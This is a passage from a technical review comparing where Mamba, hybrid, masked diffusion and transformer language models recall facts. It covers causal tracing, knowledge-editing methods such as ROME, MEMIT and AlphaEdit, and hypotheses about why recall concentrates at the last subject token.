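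It isn't obvious which neighbouring blocks to edit. Liu and colleagues edited layers 4 to 8 of 32 in LLaMA3-8B and layers 13 to 17 of 48 in GPT2-XL. The same relative depths in Mamba-2.8b would be about blocks 8 to 16 and blocks 17 to 23. The single edits to W_o rule out blocks much above 43 but don't show which lower range is best for many edits. Mamba may also need a range with more blocks, because each W_o has half as many independent directions in which to store new facts as the second MLP matrix in Pythia-2.8b. A key for W_o has 5,120 numbers, compared with 10,240 for the Pythia matrix.

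Some transformers have failed such checks. AlphaEdit reached an efficacy of only 45.3 percent in Gemma2-2B, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect a normalization step after the MLP. AlphaEdit doesn't account for this step, which rescales the edited matrix's output before it reaches the residual stream. In Mamba-1, W_o writes directly into the residual stream, so this problem shouldn't arise. AlphaEdit also failed in Phi-3, but that result is less informative because the unedited model scored close to 50 percent on all three measures.

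### Mamba-2: separate projections and another normalization

In Mamba-1, an edit to W_a also changes Δ, B and C, because the block derives all three from c. In Mamba-2, separate projections compute them from the block's input, according to the equations in *StateX* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Editing the projection for the content would therefore leave Δ, B and C unchanged at the same token in the same block. If edits to W_a generalized poorly in early layers because they also changed Δ, B and C, this weakness could disappear in Mamba-2.

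On the other hand, W_o's key could become less stable in Mamba-2, which has a much larger memory. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's memory holds 25 million numbers across all layers, compared with about 5.2 million in Mamba-2.8b. With more of the preceding text available, s ⊗ g at "Jordan" could vary more between contexts.

The Mamba-2 design by Dao and Gu (2024) also normalizes s ⊗ g just before W_o. This normalization comes before the edited matrix, unlike Gemma-2's, which comes after it, so ROME and MEMIT can use the normalized product as the key. The causal tracing analysis would need more revision, because changing s or g in one channel now rescales all the others. The earlier formula, which splits the change in the product into three terms, therefore no longer describes what reaches W_o.

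Falcon-Mamba has the same three matrices to edit as Mamba-1, but the best blocks could be different in this larger model.

### Mamba-3: a different recurrence

*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed the recurrence and corrected the description of the older models. The Mamba-1 paper gives a longer formula for B̄, but the released code uses the approximation B̄_i = Δ_i B_i, as does Mamba-2. The two formulas give similar values when the step size Δ is small. With A = −1 and B = 1, a step size of 0.1 gives a B̄ of 0.095 under the paper's formula and 0.1 in the code, while a step size of 1 gives 0.63 and 1.

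In Mamba-3, each step also adds input from the previous token:

z_i = α_i z_(i−1) + β_i B_(i−1) c_(i−1) + γ_i B_i c_i

Here α_i sets the decay, and β_i and γ_i weight the two inputs. Lahoti and colleagues found that this change, together with constant terms added to B and C, can replace the short convolution.

Without the convolution, the leak that complicated knockout in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 could disappear. A token would enter the memory once directly and once through the next step. If the coefficients stay fixed, both contributions are linear, so an experimenter could subtract them exactly. But the model would also lose its four-token window for combining the parts of a name, so a subject's key might become distinctive at different layers.

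Mamba-3 also makes the memory complex-valued, which amounts to rotating its contents by angles that depend on the input. If an edit writes a new value into the memory at "Jordan", the words that follow determine how much that value rotates as well as how much it decays. Edits to the content projection could therefore be more sensitive to wording than in Mamba-2. W_o acts after the readout, so an edit there would avoid this problem within its own block. Mamba-3 layers can also alternate with MLPs, in which case an editor could change the usual MLP matrix instead.

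### Hybrids: MLPs and attention return

Many hybrids include MLPs. Nemotron-H has 24 recurrent layers, 24 MLPs and 4 attention layers, for a total of 52. ROME and MEMIT could edit the MLPs as they do in a transformer, but the Mamba results don't show whether the MLPs recall facts alone or together with the recurrent layers.

The transfer to the end of the prompt could also work differently. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, studied two-step questions, such as finding a ball by first working out who owns it. They copied the state at the last prompt token from one story into another and recorded where the model turned the owner's name into a place. In Nemotron-H, the four attention layers accounted for 95 percent of this conversion on one task and 86 percent on another. But the answers were in the prompt, so the experiment measured copying rather than recall from the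 weights.

If attention also extracts stored facts, the limit on where edits work could depend on where the last attention layer is. A new value written at "Jordan" above that layer can reach later tokens only through recurrent memory. Such an edit might still work, since four of the seven hybrids that Kale and colleagues tested could read a fact from memory after the last attention layer. Replacing the fact there multiplied the odds of the corresponding answer by 1.3 to 2.7. Testing single edits in each of Nemotron-H's MLPs would show whether efficacy falls just above the last attention layer.

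## Why would Mamba and transformers recall facts in the same place?

Mamba-2.8b has its early site at the last subject token, as GPT models do, although it has no attention heads or MLPs. Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that the cause is the training task, since both kinds of model learn to predict each token from the ones before it. In "Michael Jordan", the first name could also refer to the singer Michael Jackson, so the basketball player is identifiable only at "Jordan". The researchers suggest that the last subject token is the one point where recognizing the subject becomes "both possible and useful", and that models organize recall around it whatever components they have.

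Recall first becomes possible at the last token of Jordan's name, because the design of these models gives no earlier position access to the full name. A model could still carry his identity to the end of the prompt and look up his sport there. A plausible reason models look it up earlier is that training scores the prediction at every token. A text about Jordan may go on to mention his team, sport or birthplace, and attributes retrieved once at his name can help with all of these predictions.

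Sen Sharma and colleagues expect future left-to-right architectures to show similar locality. If their hypothesis is right, the early site should stay at the last subject token even when the prompt puts the relation first, as in "The capital of France is", because that token is still the first position where the model has seen the full name. However, the model has already processed "capital" by then, so it could retrieve only Paris instead of a range of facts about France. Tracing the two word orders separately in Mamba would test whether the site stays in place.

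Evidence from models that read in both directions could weaken the hypothesis but not refute it, because the hypothesis concerns only left-to-right models. If bidirectional models also have an early site at the last subject token, something other than reading order can produce that site, and might do so in Mamba too.

### Models that read in both directions

Masked diffusion language models are trained on texts in which a mask token replaces a random share of the tokens. The model predicts the missing tokens from the words on both sides, so the vector at "Michael" can include information from "Jordan", and both vectors can include information from "professionally played". To generate text, the model starts with a row of masks and fills them in over several steps.

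*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* traced facts in two masked diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and in a left-to-right transformer matched to each in size and depth. It used causal tracing with noise and measured the answer's probability at the first of eight masks after the prompt. All four models had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs of the early to middle layers, and a late site at the answer position.

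The early site was much weaker in the diffusion models, even for facts with similar clean probabilities. The table shows how much of the lost probability restoration recovered at the peak, in percent:

| Probability in the clean run | LLaMA-3-8B (left to right) | LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | Qwen2.5-7B (left to right) | Dream-7B (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 71 | 21 | 84 | 34 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 78 | 14 | 77 | 35 |
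| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86 | 49 | 93 | 67 |

The study concludes that the diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. The intervention itself may also contribute to the lower peaks. In a left-to-right model, only the earlier tokens of the name can pass corruption to the last subject token. In a diffusion model, the words after the name also take in the corruption and can pass it back to the restored token in higher layers. Restoring one position could then recover less, even if that position played the same role in recall in both kinds of model.

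Gradient attribution, a check that doesn't add noise, gave the same location. It uses derivatives to estimate how much each MLP output contributes to the answer in the clean run. Attribution was strongest at the last subject token in both diffusion models.

Dream is a weak test of the reading-order hypothesis because its training started from the weights of Qwen2.5. It may have kept the early site that Qwen2.5 developed as a left-to-right model. Both models also show a smaller effect in early attention layers, which is some evidence of such inheritance.

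The study tested three more diffusion models, but they add little independent evidence because DiffuLLaMA started from LLaMA-2, DiffuGPT-m started from GPT-2-medium, and LLaDA-1.5 is LLaDA-8B with further alignment training. LLaDA-8B is the only independent case, and it has the weakest early site of the four models in the table.

DiffuGPT-m does show that the site can move. GPT-2-medium has its strongest effect at the last subject token, but DiffuGPT-m, the diffusion model converted from it, has its strongest effect at the first. This would make sense if left-to-right reading had kept recall at the end of the name and the conversion removed that constraint. However, DiffuGPT-m has only 355 million parameters, and DiffuLLaMA went through a similar conversion without such a shift. Edits to DiffuGPT-m still worked best at the last subject token, with an efficacy of 91 percent, compared with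 62 percent at the first.

### Merging the relation into the subject

Two models can recall facts in a similar place through different computations. In GPT models, the vector at the subject collects many attributes, and the relation later determines which one the model uses. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) reports that diffusion models appear to combine subject and relation much earlier.

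They replaced the subject with mask tokens, which appear in the model's training, instead of adding noise. In LLaDA-8B, restoring the states of the first nine layers at the subject's positions gave an indirect effect of 0.936. Restoring only the first layer's attention and the next eight MLPs gave 0.943, so these parts account for essentially the whole effect.

To find out what the first attention layer contributes, Guo and colleagues let the subject's tokens attend to only one group of tokens at a time in that layer:

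| Tokens that the subject could attend to | Indirect effect | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.238 | 100 percent |
| The relation | 0.199 | 84 percent |
| The subject's own tokens | 0.049 | 21 percent |
| Each token only itself | 0.008 | 3 percent |
| The masked answer | −0.008 | 0 percent |

They conclude that this layer merges the wording of the relation into the subject's vector, and that the early MLPs look up the fact for that combination. The table alone only partly supports this. The 84 percent is a share of a modest effect, so the relation's words restore only about a fifth of the lost probability. These words are also the same in the clean and corrupted runs, so what they send in the first layer can carry information about Jordan only through the attention weights his name assigns to them. It is unclear how much of the 0.199 comes from recognizing Jordan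 and how much from favouring answers that are common for the relation.

A retrieval experiment gives more direct evidence that the relation enters the subject's vector. Guo and colleagues took the vector at an entity's name in a question and searched for the most similar vector in a collection of short texts, each stating one fact. Each entity had four texts, so finding the right one required information about the relation. When they subtracted what the relation's words had contributed to the name's vector in the first layer, accuracy in choosing among the four texts fell to chance, although the vectors still identified the entity every time. When they inserted the contribution of a different relation, the search shifted toward that relation's fact.

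Mamba can't combine the subject and relation in this way when the relation comes after the subject. It could with "The capital of France is", because the Conv + SSM path can bring "capital" to "France". To test this, one could keep the subject, swap a relation placed before it, and then restore the vector at the subject. If restoring the vector changed the answer, it would show that Mamba's subject vector also carries the relation when the relation comes first.

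### Does reading order still explain the pattern?

Part of the pattern is unavoidable in LLaDA, as it is in Mamba and GPT, because the effect has to move from the subject to the answer somewhere in the network. Guo and colleagues also reversed the experiment, hiding the subject and keeping the object visible. The early effect then moved to the object, as one would expect if the site depends on which entity identifies the fact.

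A late shift away from the subject doesn't seem to require left-to-right processing either. In LLaDA-8B, the effect stayed at the subject for most of the network and moved to the masked answer at around layers 25 to 28 of 32, somewhat later in relative depth than in Mamba-2.8b.

Reading order can explain the preference for the last token of the name in Mamba and GPT, where earlier tokens lack the full name. But the last token also has an advantage in LLaDA, where every token has access to the full name. Guo and colleagues compared edits at different positions on 1,000 facts that they had not used to choose the position. Edits at the first and last subject tokens succeeded at similar rates on the edited prompts (97.5 and 98.2 percent), but the gap was much larger on paraphrases (67.6 and 82.1 percent). They suggest that later tokens of a name collect more of the surrounding context, even when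 all the tokens have access to it.

Left-to-right reading may be enough to put recall at the last subject token, but the LLaDA results suggest that it isn't necessary. The early sites are stronger in the left-to-right models, which is consistent with reading order sharpening the preference for that token. But LLaDA and LLaMA also differ in their training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reading order.

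### Transformers differ among themselves

The claim that Mamba recalls facts "as transformers do" also depends on transformers sharing one pattern. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* compared 17 left-to-right models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that the models completed correctly. Early layers at the last subject token were important in all the families, but which module mattered there differed between families.

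The study used three tests, and they don't agree. When it restored module outputs after adding noise, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B depended mainly on early MLPs, while Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it showed large effects in early attention. The second test was a form of path blocking. The table shows how much of the indirect effect disappeared when the study blocked the layers where each module's effects were most concentrated:

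| Model | Attention blocked | MLP blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31 percent | 70 percent |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11 percent | 89 percent |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 percent | 84 percent |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0 percent | 84 percent |

By this test, the MLPs matter most in every model. The third test set a module's output at the last subject token to zero over five layers, then counted subject-related tokens among the top 50, as Geva and colleagues had done. This time, removing early attention greatly reduced the count in the two Qwen-based models. The study gives this result more weight because information can bypass a single blocked attention layer.

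The tests may also measure different steps. Early attention in Qwen could prepare the subject's vector for the MLPs, which then retrieve the attributes. Removing attention would then prevent retrieval, but blocking it would have little effect once the prepared vector had been restored. This preparation can't just be gathering a name's tokens, because the difference between the families remained for single-token subjects.

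Results for Qwen also vary between studies. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found that MLPs carried most of the early effect in Qwen2.5-7B and that attention was secondary. Some models are also exceptions within their own families. Early attention contributed notably in GPT-2 Large, and removing it from LLaMA-3.2-3B caused a clear drop in related tokens.

No single design choice explains the split. For example, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B have MLPs of similar inner width (14,336 and 13,824) and use the same type of attention, in which several heads share keys and values. Yet the study places recall in early MLPs in LLaMA and in early attention in Qwen.

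A Mamba block combines the jobs of attention and MLPs in one update, so the comparison with transformers is safest at the level of tokens and approximate depth and can't extend to the choice between attention and MLPs. If early attention is essential in some transformers, Mamba's Conv + SSM path could also do more at the early site than move information between tokens. Blocking s there reduces the indirect effect, which is consistent with this but doesn't distinguish retrieving attributes from assembling the name.

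### Shared training data or a shared residual stream?

Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b were trained on the same text, which could explain their similarity just as well as reading order does. But GPT-2, LLaMA and Qwen have different training sets, and all recall facts in early layers at the last subject token. Models therefore don't need a shared corpus to recall facts in the same place, so the particular text Mamba and Pythia share is unlikely to explain their similarity.

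Results from the DeepSeek models also suggest that later training on similar material doesn't erase earlier differences. DeepSeek made these models by distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. In the restoration test, the models built on Qwen still had strong effects in early attention, while the one built on LLaMA did not.

A broader version is harder to exclude, because all these models learn from human language. Names usually appear as unbroken sequences of tokens, and English often puts the more distinctive part of a person's name last. These patterns could favour the last subject token in LLaDA too, even without any constraint on reading order. But they wouldn't favour it for names like "Eiffel Tower", where the distinctive word comes first.

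The third candidate is the residual stream, which Mamba, GPT and the diffusion transformers all have. Information that a layer writes at "Jordan" stays at that position unless later updates cancel it, and it reaches other positions only if some component moves it. This design makes it easy to build up information about a subject at its own tokens and transfer it later. It would explain why the effect stays at the subject for so many layers in LLaDA, but not why the last token of the name matters more than the first.

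Sen Sharma and colleagues cite evidence from a different task that fits this account. Grazzi and colleagues (2024) applied linear probes to Mamba's intermediate states while the model solved regression problems given in the prompt. The error fell more or less steadily from layer to layer in both Mamba and transformers, as though each layer improved on a running estimate. This result concerns learning from the prompt rather than recall from the weights, but it is another case in which a tool developed for transformers also works on Mamba.

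These explanations are compatible. The residual stream may keep recall at the subject, while reading order and the structure of names favour its last token. Training two Mamba models on the same corpus, one with every text reversed, would help separate the effects of reading order and name structure. The reversed model would reach "Jordan" before "Michael", so the reading-order hypothesis predicts an early site at "Michael". If the site remained at "Jordan", the structure of names would be the more likely cause.
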